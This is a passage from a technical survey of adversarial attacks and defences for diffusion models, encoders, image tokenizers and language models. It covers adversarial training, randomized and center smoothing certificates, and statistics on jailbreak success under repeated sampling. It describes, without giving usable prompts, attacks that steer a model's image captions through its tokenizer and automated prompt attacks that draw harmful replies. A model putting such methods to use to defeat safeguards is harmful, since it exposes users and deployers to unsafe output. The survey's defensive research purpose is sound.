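The main experiments tested resistance to corrupted training data. Briglia and colleagues added random noise to 90% of the training images and computed FID against the clean images. The program had no information about which images were noisy or how strong the noise was. Because the noise was random, these experiments do not test resistance to an adversary, who would choose the noise to harm the model.

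| Training images | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: adversarial | CelebA: ordinary | CelebA: adversarial | Bedrooms: ordinary | Bedrooms: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.2 | 28.68 | 3.49 | 19.83 | 9.90 | 57.13 |
| 90% corrupted, noise level 0.1 | 58.05 | 24.70 | 54.90 | 14.54 | 53.81 | 44.07 |
| 90% corrupted, noise level 0.2 | 102.68 | 24.81 | 96.03 | 16.53 | 95.85 | 44.27 |

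The ordinary model reproduced the noise in its training images, while the adversarially trained model removed much of it. Adversarial training helped less with 256 by 256 pixel images of bedrooms than with the smaller images, at least at the lower noise level.

Training with adversarial perturbations worked much better than training with random ones. On CIFAR-10 at noise level 0.1, adversarial perturbations gave an FID of 24.70 and random ones gave 79.21. The paper describes the result with random perturbations as far better than the baseline, but at this noise level it was worse than the 58.05 from ordinary training. Random perturbations helped only at the higher noise level, where they gave 68.04 and ordinary training gave 102.68.

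The researchers also compared their method with one by Daras and colleagues that normally uses information about the noise level and which images are noisy. When they removed or falsified some of this information, the older method's FID on the noisy data rose to between 94.5 and 109.7. But in one version of the test, the information about which images were noisy was right only 10% of the time, which is worse than having none. The comparison shows that the older method depends on accurate information, but gives little evidence about which method is better when that information is available.

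Adversarial training made the models worse on clean data, raising the FID on CIFAR-10 from 7.2 to 28.68. The generated pictures were smoother, with less background clutter and fine detail. Briglia and colleagues suggest that FID may penalise the model for removing noise already in the photographs. That may account for part of the increase, but a model that omits real texture has also learned the distribution less accurately.

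The equivariance target may itself cause some of this smoothing. In the one-number example, the clean value was always 0, so any change in the input was noise. If clean values instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an input that is higher by 0.15 could contain more noise or come from a brighter picture. The best estimate of the noise then rises by only 0.075, not the 0.3 that the target requires, and the best estimate of the clean value rises by 0.13. A network that attributes the whole change to noise removes part of the picture. If the standard deviation of clean values is only 0.1, the best noise estimate rises by 0.29, so the target is nearly right. The target should therefore work best for changes that rarely occur in real pictures, and it should do more damage to genuine detail.

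The table is consistent with this explanation. On all three image collections, the adversarially trained model had a better FID after training on noisy images than on clean ones. Noise that remained after training may have offset some of the missing detail. Increasing λ from 0.3 to 0.5 also made the images too smooth, so choosing λ is partly a tradeoff between robustness and detail.

Diffusion models sometimes memorise training images and reproduce them almost exactly, and less attention to detail can reduce this. Briglia and colleagues generated 50,000 images with each CIFAR-10 model and compared them with the training set. The adversarially trained model produced fewer near-copies.

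### Attacks during sampling

A separate set of experiments tested an adversary that had full access to the network and could change the noisy image at some or all of the 1,000 sampling steps. At each attacked step, it searched for a perturbation that would move the predicted next image as far as possible while keeping the change to each value within the normal amount of random noise at that step.

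Briglia and colleagues tried a one-step attack, 20-step PGD, and a version of PGD that averaged gradients over five random noise draws. The averaging serves the same purpose as in AdvDM.

| Steps attacked | Ordinary, one-step attack | Adversarial, one-step attack | Ordinary, averaged PGD | Adversarial, averaged PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 49.8 | 19.29 | 57.6 | 25.9 |
| 500 | 131.7 | 52.0 | 132.7 | 61.2 |
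| 750 | 190.4 | 90.7 | 195.99 | 100.2 |
| 1,000 | 243.4 | 127.7 | 248.6 | 132.6 |

In every comparison, the adversarially trained model's FID was about half the ordinary model's, or lower. It also did better under the stronger attack, although it had trained on one-step perturbations. This is encouraging because Mądry and colleagues found that classifiers trained on one-step attacks can fail completely against PGD. But the attacks still affected both models, and both produced poor images when the adversary altered every step.

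The baseline for these figures is unclear because the dataset is not named, and 19.29 under attack is lower than the 28.68 reported for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model without an attack. The figures may come from another dataset or training run. They can be used to compare the two models under attack, but not to estimate how much damage the attack did.

A stronger attack may also exist. Each search was designed to disrupt the next step, but an adversary would normally care about the final picture. A small change that seems unimportant at one step might do more damage later, and these searches were not designed to find such changes.

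The researchers acknowledge that the threat model is also unrealistic, because an adversary who could alter the image during sampling could instead replace the finished picture. They therefore describe the attack as a way to study the model's sensitivity. The experiments did not include malicious text prompts or attacks like AdvDM, which alter a photograph before a person gives it to an image editor.

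### Training against the model's own errors

Sampling can also cause errors in a diffusion model without an adversary. During training, the network's inputs are real images mixed with noise, but during sampling they are images that the network has partly produced itself. A slight error at one step gives the next step an unfamiliar input, which can lead to a larger error. Language models have the same problem, called exposure bias, because they are trained on human text but must continue their own output when generating.

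In *Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) derive a form of adversarial training from this mismatch. They cannot easily compute which inputs the sampler will produce, but assume the distribution of those inputs is close to the training distribution. The network should therefore perform well on the worst distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution. This approach is called distributionally robust optimisation.

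They prove that the problem is equivalent to predicting noise from images with a particular perturbation added. The exact perturbation is unknown, so they train on the worst one within a small radius η:

$$\min_\theta\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\varepsilon}\left[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\eta}\Big\|\hat\varepsilon_\theta(x_t+\delta,t)-\varepsilon-\frac{\delta}{s_t}\Big\|_2^2\right]$$

In this formula, δ is the change to the noisy image, and dividing it by the noise scale gives the change in the noise. In the one-number example, the image value rises by 0.15, so the target rises by 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3, to 1.5. Wang and colleagues started from sampling errors and arrived at the same equivariant target as Briglia and colleagues.

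Their target uses the true noise, and the search maximises the same error that training reduces, so the method is closer to the classifier's min-max formula. It also takes little compute, because each gradient computation updates both the perturbation and the network. With the same number of network updates, it was 2.6 times as fast as training with three-step PGD and gave similar or better images.

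Wang and colleagues trained an existing image generator further in several ways. The table gives FID for one common sampler with 10 or 50 steps.

| Further training | CIFAR-10, 10 steps | CIFAR-10, 50 steps | ImageNet, 10 steps | ImageNet, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.62 | 4.55 | 27.63 | 5.30 |
| Ordinary | 21.94 | 4.34 | 27.82 | 5.26 |
| Random perturbations, unchanged target | 20.09 | 3.42 | 22.60 | 3.83 |
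| Adversarial perturbations, shifted target | 15.88 | 3.34 | 19.18 | 4.01 |

The gains were largest with few steps, when each step is longer and errors matter more. They almost disappeared on ImageNet with another sampler and 200 steps, where FID was 4.34 after adversarial training and 4.38 after ordinary further training. The method also helped latent consistency models, which produce an image from a text prompt in one to eight steps. At eight steps, FID fell from 12.62 to 10.68, and the images matched their prompts about as well as before.

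Random perturbations with an unchanged target sometimes helped, even though the one-number example shows that this target is wrong, because the network cannot separate the perturbation from the original noise. If the added noise is random and a tenth as large as the original noise, the best guess of the original is about 99% of the total. The network therefore still learns to respond to noise, with only a small bias. The invariance loss is more damaging because it directly penalises any difference between the two predictions. Even so, the unchanged target was unreliable. On CIFAR-10 with five steps of a different sampler, it gave an FID of 43.15, against 29.30 for ordinary further training.

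Adversarial training also needed careful tuning of the search step length. In the CIFAR-10 test with ten steps, a length of 0.1 gave an FID of 15.88, while 0.05 gave 25.48 and 0.5 gave 27.57, both worse than ordinary further training. With 50 steps, the length mattered much less.

Briglia and colleagues found that adversarial training harmed image quality on clean data, while Wang and colleagues found that it improved quality. The size of the perturbations may explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 setting used at most five search steps of length 0.1, for a total length of at most 0.5, or about 0.009 per value when spread evenly over 3,072 values. At a noise scale of 0.5, Briglia and colleagues allowed changes of about 0.28 per value. Such large perturbations help a model ignore heavy noise but also teach it to discard more detail. The studies also differed in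 other ways, including whether they began with a trained model, so this explanation remains untested.

These experiments tested how well a model handles its own sampling errors. The results concern image quality without an adversary, although the paper's title includes the words "adversarial robustness". Briglia and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues did not demonstrate resistance to attacks or noisy data. Training on adversarial perturbations can be useful even when the aim is not to resist an adversary.

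### Autoencoders and other encoders

An encoder should usually be invariant to small perturbations. If two photographs look the same, they should have nearly the same latent code, and the decoder should produce nearly the same picture from both. This matters for latent diffusion models because, as Xue and Chen found, the encoder is much easier to attack than the denoising process.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, retrained the encoder of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. For each image *x*, a ten-step PGD search changed every pixel value by up to 8/255 and looked for the perturbation that most damaged the reconstruction. The program then trained the encoder to reduce

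$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(D(E(x+\delta)),x\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(D(E(x+\delta)),x\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}(x)$$

*E* is the encoder and *D* the decoder. The first two terms compare the reconstruction of the perturbed image with the clean image, by pixel values and by a perceptual distance. Since the target is *x* and not *x* + δ, the autoencoder learns to remove the perturbation.

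The last term keeps the new encoder's codes for clean images close to the original ones by comparing the mean and spread of each code. Without this term, the encoder could learn robust codes that the existing diffusion model could not use. Lee and colleagues left the decoder unchanged for the same reason. They used 100,000 images and 5,000 training steps, much less than training an image generator from scratch requires.

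The new encoder reconstructed clean images slightly better by most measures. On ImageNet, PSNR rose from 23.53 to 24.48 and FID fell from 3.71 to 3.09. LPIPS worsened slightly, from 0.15 to 0.16, even though the training loss included it. Lee and colleagues also trained new diffusion models with the old and new encoders. Their FIDs were almost equal, at 91.54 and 91.27, but both models were trained only briefly and produced poor images, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the new encoder would affect a good generator.

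These results challenge the view that adversarial training must harm quality. Lee and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks. They report that their encoder was more robust than the original against both Nightshade, which alters training images so that a model asked for one thing draws another, and the protective perturbations made by PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze.

That result is bad for artists because a copyist who uses a robust encoder can better resist tools designed to mislead the standard one.

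A search during training can miss the worst perturbation, so *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) proposes training a variational autoencoder on an upper bound on the loss across all allowed perturbations. This is harder than for a classifier because each input leads to a distribution of codes, so the calculation has to cover a potentially infinite set of distributions. The method keeps the problem manageable by examining only a limited region of codes.

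*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applies the same invariance target to the encoders of world models, which predict how an environment will change. A method called FARE keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder and trains a second copy to encode each perturbed image as the frozen copy encodes the clean one. The trained encoder must remove the adversary's signal but keep the information needed to recover the state of the environment. Training on images from the task itself helped it separate the two.

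### Language models

Many language models accept images, and some use an image tokenizer to do so. The tokenizer's encoder turns an image into a sequence of vectors, then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The language model receives these entries as tokens.

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, showed that an adversary can use the tokenizer to control a language model's description of a picture. The adversary alters the picture until its tokens match those of another picture that fits the desired caption, much as Kos and colleagues did with latent codes. The adversary does not need access to the language model, which typically has ten to a hundred times as many parameters as the tokenizer.

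To defend against such attacks, the researchers adapted FARE and trained the tokenizer's encoder with

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big\|h_i^{\theta}(x+\delta)-h_i^{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here *h*ᵢ is the vector for the *i*th token before the codebook lookup, and "orig" marks the original encoder. The search looks for the perturbation that moves these vectors furthest, and training brings them back to their values for the clean image. Training needs no labels or captions and leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

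The codebook can make the token exactly invariant to a perturbation, because the token doesn't change if the perturbed list of numbers stays nearest to the same codebook entry. But a very small change can switch the token if the list is close to the boundary between two entries.

The researchers tested the UniTok tokenizer on three image classification tasks. The table gives its average accuracy (%) against AutoAttack with two limits on the change to each pixel value.

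| Limit used in training | No attack | Attack up to 2/255 | Attack up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 82.4 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
| 8/255 | 77.8 | 65.1 | 50.1 |
| 12/255 | 72.8 | 61.8 | 51.5 |
| 16/255 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 49.3 |

The adversary in these tests had access to the labels and the whole classifier, although the tokenizer had been trained without labels. Larger training limits traded accuracy on clean images for accuracy under attack, but beyond 12/255 they reduced both.

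The averages combine very different results across tasks. With a training limit of 8/255, accuracy under the stronger attack was 82.7% on Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished classes, and 23.6% on the full ImageNet, which has a thousand. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also put the new tokenizer into a language model and report greater robustness when the model described pictures or answered questions about them.

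A robust image tokenizer does not protect a model against malicious text. Developers can apply adversarial training to text by searching for a prompt that produces a harmful reply and then training the model to refuse it. But this method has the same weaknesses as the automated prompt search it relies on, which Rando and colleagues describe. Developers can speed up the search by perturbing the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model. Most of these perturbations don't match any text a user could type, so resistance to them is useful only if it also helps against real prompts.

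The right training target depends on how the prompt changes. The model should still refuse if someone rephrases a request for bomb-making instructions, but its reply has to change if someone replaces "Paris" with "Rome" in a request for directions. Unlike a diffusion model, a language model has no formula that gives the correct new output for each change in the input. Training only on refusals would reward a chatbot that refuses everything, so developers also have to train it to answer ordinary requests, including harmless ones that resemble attacks.

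## Certificates when the output is not a label

Adversarial training and attack tests both depend on a search that can miss the worst perturbation, whereas a certificate covers every allowed perturbation. Certificates for large classifiers mainly come from randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the labels predicted for noisy copies of the input. A majority vote doesn't work on generated images or text, so a certificate for a generative model has to bound something else.

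### Randomized smoothing for classifiers

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work builds on. A program makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs the classifier *f* on all of them and returns the most common label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

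Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each value. Suppose the most common label has probability *p*₁ and the runner-up has probability *p*₂. The smoothed classifier *g* then returns the same label for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *p*. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius for those two probabilities is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. An adversary limited to that radius could change one value by 0.64, or 100 values by 0.064 each.

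The guarantee holds because a small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by much less than its width, so most of the cloud stays where it was. In the worst case, the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the perturbation, and *p*₁ falls to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$$

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can reduce the majority from 90% to 75%, and one of length 0.64 can reduce it to 50%. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the classifier, so the method works with a network of any size. They also prove that no larger radius is possible without more information about the classifier.

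The table gives their results on ImageNet. The last column shows each radius as a change to every colour value at once in a 224 by 224 pixel image.

| Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean images | Equivalent change to every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 2.0/255 |

The program cannot compute *p*₁ exactly, so it estimates a lower bound from samples, and the number of samples limits the radius. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, *p*₁ is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.75 when σ is 0.5. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises to 1.60.

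### Why voting and averaging fail

If a chatbot gives 1,000 different replies to 1,000 noisy copies of a picture, each reply gets one vote. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that smoothing is essentially useless when every distinct answer counts as a class, because there are as many classes as possible texts. Generated images pose the same problem, since two of them almost never match in every pixel.

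Averaging works when the output is a single number. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses it to certify that a numerical prediction stays within a chosen distance of its value on the clean input. But averaging is not defined for text, and it blurs images. If the noise moves a boat left in half of the images and right in the other half, the average shows two faint boats.

A program can also certify each output value separately. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) describes how to compute an interval for each value from its mean or median over the noisy copies. But the separate medians may not form a coherent image, and the intervals do not show whether many small errors could combine into a false shape.

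### Center smoothing

Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, replaced the vote with a measure of closeness. They treat the outputs as points in a metric space, which is a set with a distance *d* between any two points. The distance must be the same in both directions and obey the triangle inequality, *d*(*a*, *c*) ≤ *d*(*a*, *b*) + *d*(*b*, *c*). A ball 𝓑(*z*, *r*) contains every output within distance *r* of *z*. The smoothed model returns the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the outputs from noisy inputs:

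$$\bar f(x)=\arg\min_z\; r\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)\in\mathcal B(z,r)\big)\ge\tfrac12$$

A few very unusual outputs would shift an average, but they do not move this centre.

Suppose the adversary can change *x* into any *x*′ within a Euclidean distance of ε₁. Let *R* be large enough that the ball of radius *R* around the original centre holds more than half of the outputs for every such *x*′. The theorem then states that

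$$d\big(\bar f(x),\bar f(x')\big)\le 2R$$

The old and new centres are at most 2*R* apart because at least one output lies within *R* of both. For the attacked input, the ball of radius *R* around the old centre holds more than half of the outputs, and the ball around the new centre holds at least half, so the two balls share at least one output. The new ball is the smallest one that holds half of the outputs, so its radius is at most *R*.

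Finding *R* does not require testing every *x*′. Whether an output falls inside a given ball is a yes-or-no question, so the formula of Cohen and colleagues limits how much the probability of "yes" can fall. To hold more than half of the outputs after the attack, the ball must hold at least this share before it:

$$p=\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\tfrac12+\Delta\big)+\frac{\epsilon_1}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Δ is a small margin for sampling error. With Δ = 0.05, the ball must contain 87% of the outputs if the perturbation can be as long as σ, and 98.3% if it can be as long as 2σ.

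With Kumar and Goldstein's default settings, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Add noise to the input 10,000 times and run the model on each copy.
2. Choose the output with the smallest median distance to the others.
3. Draw 10,000 new outputs and check that about half fall inside the ball around the chosen output. If too few do, return no answer.
4. Draw a million more outputs and find the radius *R̂* that covers the share *p*, plus 0.16 percentage points for sampling error.
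5. Certify that no allowed perturbation moves the answer by more than 3*R̂*.

The factor is 3 instead of 2 because finding the exact centre is too hard for many distance measures, and the approximation in step 2 can give a ball twice as wide as necessary. An advantage of the approximation is that the answer is always a real output of the model, not a blurred mixture. The certificate holds with at least 99% probability. The procedure fails if ε₁ is too large relative to the noise. When ε₁ is three times σ, for example, step 4 would need more than 100% of the outputs.

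Some useful distances do not satisfy the triangle inequality. LPIPS, for example, sums squared differences and satisfies only the weaker inequality *d*(*a*, *c*) ≤ 2(*d*(*a*, *b*) + *d*(*b*, *c*)). The method still works, but the certified distance rises to 10*R̂*.

### Tests on generators, autoencoders and a face detector

Kumar and Goldstein tested the LPIPS version on BigGAN, a network that turns a latent code of 128 numbers into a 128 by 128 pixel image. They used 50 random codes and certified perturbations of length 0.01 to 0.05. If the numbers in a code follow a standard normal distribution, the code has a length of about 11.3, so even the largest of these perturbations is less than half a percent of it. The certified distance grew quickly with the perturbation because of the factor of ten. The smoothed model's images still looked much like the original model's. (The paper gives Δ =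 0.8 for this test, which must be a misprint because Δ cannot exceed 0.5.)

They also certified autoencoders and networks that reconstruct an image from 256 measurements, on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images. In one test, they used Euclidean distance to compare center smoothing with an older bound for averaged outputs. When the perturbation was twice as long as σ, the older bound allowed a CIFAR-10 output to move by 37.69, although no two such images can be more than 55.4 apart. Center smoothing gave a smaller bound for every perturbation size they tried. Training the networks on noisy images improved the certificates, but the certificates were also useful for networks trained without noise.

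The easiest result to interpret came from a face detector, which returns a rectangle. For perturbations of length 0.1 to 0.5, the median certificate guaranteed that the rectangles before and after an attack would overlap by at least 80%, measured as their shared area divided by their combined area.

### What closeness does and does not establish

Center smoothing gives an upper bound on how far an adversary can move the output, the quantity used in the general definition by Schwinn and colleagues. The bound compares the smoothed model's output under attack with its own clean output, so it does not measure the quality of either. If a network erases a tumour from every noisy copy of a scan, center smoothing can still certify the output even though the tumour is missing.

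The certificate is also only as meaningful as the chosen distance. One of Kumar and Goldstein's distances compares how neighbouring pixels differ in two images, so it is zero if one image is a brighter copy of the other, which may be what a user wants. But in the test by Ryou and colleagues, LPIPS scores hardly agreed with human ratings of changes in content, and a proof about LPIPS does not correct this. The factor of ten weakens the certificate further. If nearly all noisy outputs lie within 0.05 of the centre, the certificate still allows a distance of 0.5.

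Sampling poses another problem, because an image generator's pictures for a single prompt differ so much that any ball holding half of them would probably be too wide for a useful certificate. The developer could use the same starting noise every time, but the certificate would then cover only that noise.

### Large inputs and the cost of sampling

The radius formula does not include the number of input values, so large images seem to cost nothing. That is true when the limit is on Euclidean length, but not when it is on the change to each value. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied smoothing with independent noise in each of *d* input values. They proved that the largest per-value change it can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. For Gaussian noise, the certified change is

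$$r_\infty=\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt d}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

The earlier radius of 0.64 corresponds to a change of about 3/255 in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, but less than a fifth of 1/255 in each value of a 512 by 512 colour image. Certifying the usual 8/255 for the larger image with the same probabilities would need noise with a standard deviation of about 22, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which would erase the picture.

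The proof uses a classifier that adds up all the pixel values. Random noise mostly cancels in the sum, which varies by about σ√*d*. An adversary who raises every value by ε changes the sum by ε*d*, so a change of roughly σ/√*d* per value shifts the sum as much as the noise does. Kumar and colleagues show that switching to other kinds of independent noise does not remove this dependence on *d*, and that uniform noise does worse. The result limits what smoothing can prove from the vote alone, so a real network may be more robust than its certificate guarantees.

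Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images remain recognisable with more noise. For example, averaging each block of four by four pixels in a 224 by 224 image leaves a 56 by 56 image with a quarter of the noise. This helps a classifier, which can often do without fine detail. It probably helps an image editor less, because its output has to include that detail.

Smoothing is also slow. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes slow prediction and certification as the method's main weakness. Kumar and Goldstein needed one to three minutes per input, but their models were small and fast. A diffusion model that takes five seconds per picture would need 58 days to draw a million pictures one after another. Ordinary use is slow too, because the guarantee covers only the smoothed model, which runs the original model thousands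 of times for each answer.

Seferis and colleagues estimate how much the certified radius shrinks with fewer samples. With their model, which answers questions about images, 100 samples gave about half the radius that 10,000 did. They describe the loss from using 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples as minimal, which seems to understate it. But 100 samples took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors, compared with 38 seconds for 1,000.

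### Certifying a verdict on the output

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that smoothing can certify the average value of any bounded function. A developer can therefore apply a yes-or-no test to a generator's output and certify the result.

Seferis and colleagues certified LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes an image and a text prompt and returns text. They kept the prompt fixed, added noise to the image and had a second language model judge each reply as harmful or harmless. These labels make a majority vote possible, and a perturbation of the image within the certified radius cannot change its result. Over a set of harmful prompts, the average radius was similar to those for image classifiers. Some prompts got no certificate because the model mostly gave harmful replies to the noisy images. A judge can also group replies with the same meaning, though a robot that chooses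 from a fixed list of commands needs no grouping.

The certificate covers the verdict, not each reply. If 90% of the noisy copies produce harmless replies, the rest still produce harmful ones, so the system has to return a reply from the majority group.

The judge also makes mistakes. If it errs at a rate *e* in both directions and labels a share *q* of the replies harmless, the true share is

$$p=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

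With *q* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.05, the true share is 0.94. Seferis and colleagues conclude that using *q* without a correction is safe whenever *q* is above 0.5 and *e* is below 0.5. This conclusion depends on the judge having the same error rate on harmless and harmful replies. Suppose 60% of the replies are harmless and the judge recognises all of them, but also passes 40% of the harmful ones. It labels 76% of the replies harmless, so the certificate is too optimistic.

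Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the image encoder in this kind of model instead of the reply. They average the encoder's features over noisy copies, which does no visible harm because nobody looks at the features. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match. For an attack of length ε, the similarity between the attacked and clean features is at least

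$$2\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\epsilon/\sigma\big)-1$$

*S* is the average similarity between noisy and clean features, plus one, divided by two. If that average is 0.9 and the perturbation is half as long as σ, the similarity stays above about 0.75. Xia and colleagues extend this to a guarantee about the result in tasks that compare features directly, such as finding the caption that fits an image. This guarantee does not cover what a language model writes, because similar features can still lead to different text.

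Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, certify image generators that developers have edited to remove a concept, such as violence or a celebrity's face. Their program moves the numerical representation of a prompt in a direction associated with the concept, generates images and uses a classifier to check for the concept. For violence in SDXL-Turbo, before any editing, the bound has four parts:

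| Part of the bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Altered prompts that no longer seemed to express the concept | 0.268 |
| Images in which the classifier found the concept | 0.158 |
| Error rates of the two classifiers involved | 0.271 |
| Allowance for sampling error | 0.040 |
| Total | 0.737 |

With 99% confidence, the model therefore produces violent images at most 73.7% of the time under these conditions. Most of that figure comes from uncertainty rather than from violent images.

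The bound applies to an average over randomly altered prompts, whereas an adversary looks for the worst prompt. In four of 36 combinations of model, editing method and type of concept, the success rate of ordinary attacks exceeded the certified bound. This does not contradict the theorem, because the attacks used other prompts, but it shows that the bound does not limit what an attacker can achieve. Mansi and colleagues derived about 138,000 altered prompts from only 600 originals, so the stated confidence may not extend to new prompts. LLMCert-B, a certificate for bias in language models, likewise bounds a rate over randomly drawn prompts.

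*Cert-LAS* (2026) certifies a property of the generator itself, namely that a hidden ownership mark survives limited changes to the model's parameters.

### Text prompts

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes smoothing that randomly replaces or masks words instead. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies that a text classifier's label stays the same as long as an attack changes no more than a certain number of tokens.

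The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), which covers prompts and images together, gives the example of replacing "love" with "hate". That one change can flip the prediction, so a certificate can't cover even a single changed token. A paraphrase can change nearly every token and keep the meaning. An attacker who wants a harmful reply can also write an entirely new prompt.

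Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoid measuring prompts at all. They consider chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as giving health advice, and bound the probability of an unwanted reply for every possible prompt. Their method, VALID, combines a capable language model *L* with a small guide model *G* trained only on texts about the permitted subject. *L* writes a reply *y* of *N* tokens to the prompt *x*, and the program accepts it if

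$$\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}\le kN$$

The developer chooses *k*. If the reply fails the test, *L* tries again, up to *T* times in total, and then the program refuses to answer. The probability that the combined system *M* returns *y* satisfies

$$M(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}\,T\,G(y)\quad\text{for every prompt }x$$

The program accepts a reply *y* only when *L*(*y* | *x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). With up to *T* attempts, the chance that it returns *y* is therefore at most *T* × 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). The guide never receives the prompt, so no prompt can change *G*(*y*). For example, let *k* = 5 and *T* = 1, and consider a 20-token reply about tax fraud. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.001, then *G*(*y*) is 10⁻⁶⁰ and the bound is about 10⁻³⁰. For a medical reply with a probability of 0.1 per token, the bound is far above 1 and has no effect.

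The bound applies to one exact text, but advice about tax fraud can take countless forms. Emde and colleagues acknowledge this, so they test a finite sample of forbidden replies. They suggest that a chatbot answering ten requests per second needs a limit of about 10⁻⁹ to keep forbidden replies to about one a year. But their certificate applies this limit to each reply separately, so a sample of a thousand forbidden replies could have a total probability of 10⁻⁶, or about one every 28 hours at that request rate. The guide's score also does not depend on the question, so advice that gives the wrong dose of a medicine can pass if it reads like ordinary health advice.

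## Measuring whether an attack or a defence worked

A classifier usually gives the same label every time it receives the same image, so researchers can test it once per image. A chatbot or image generator samples its output, and it may handle a request safely 99 times and fail on the hundredth. If each output fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* outputs is

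$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each output has a probability *p* = 0.01 of being a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* = 100 independent outputs is about 0.63. A test that draws one output per request would find a failure only 1% of the time.

### One output per request is too few

Many tests of chatbots use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. The reply is then always the same, so repeating the test cannot reveal a less likely, harmful reply.

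To measure how much this matters, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). A language model judged the replies. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful reply.

| Model | One greedy reply | At least one of 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
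| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests even if every reply were harmless. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms on that model's replies were rarer than this, perhaps one in 50,000 at most. False alarms could be more common for models whose refusals are less clear.

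Sampling more replies per request can also change which model looks safer. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, ran an automated attack on 100 harmful requests. With one reply per request, the attack succeeded on 20% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies per request, the rates were 87% and 79%, so Gemma looked less safe than Llama.

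The average rate of harmful replies is not enough to calculate how often at least one of several replies to the same request will be harmful. Suppose 1% of all replies are harmful. If every request carries the same 1% risk, about 63% of requests will produce at least one harmful reply in 100 attempts. If one request in 100 always produces a harmful reply and the others never do, the figure stays at 1%.

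A model that produces no failures in a test can still fail in use. After 100 clean outputs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean outputs, that upper limit falls to about 0.03%. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a service that answers a million requests a day will average one failure a day, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

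### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

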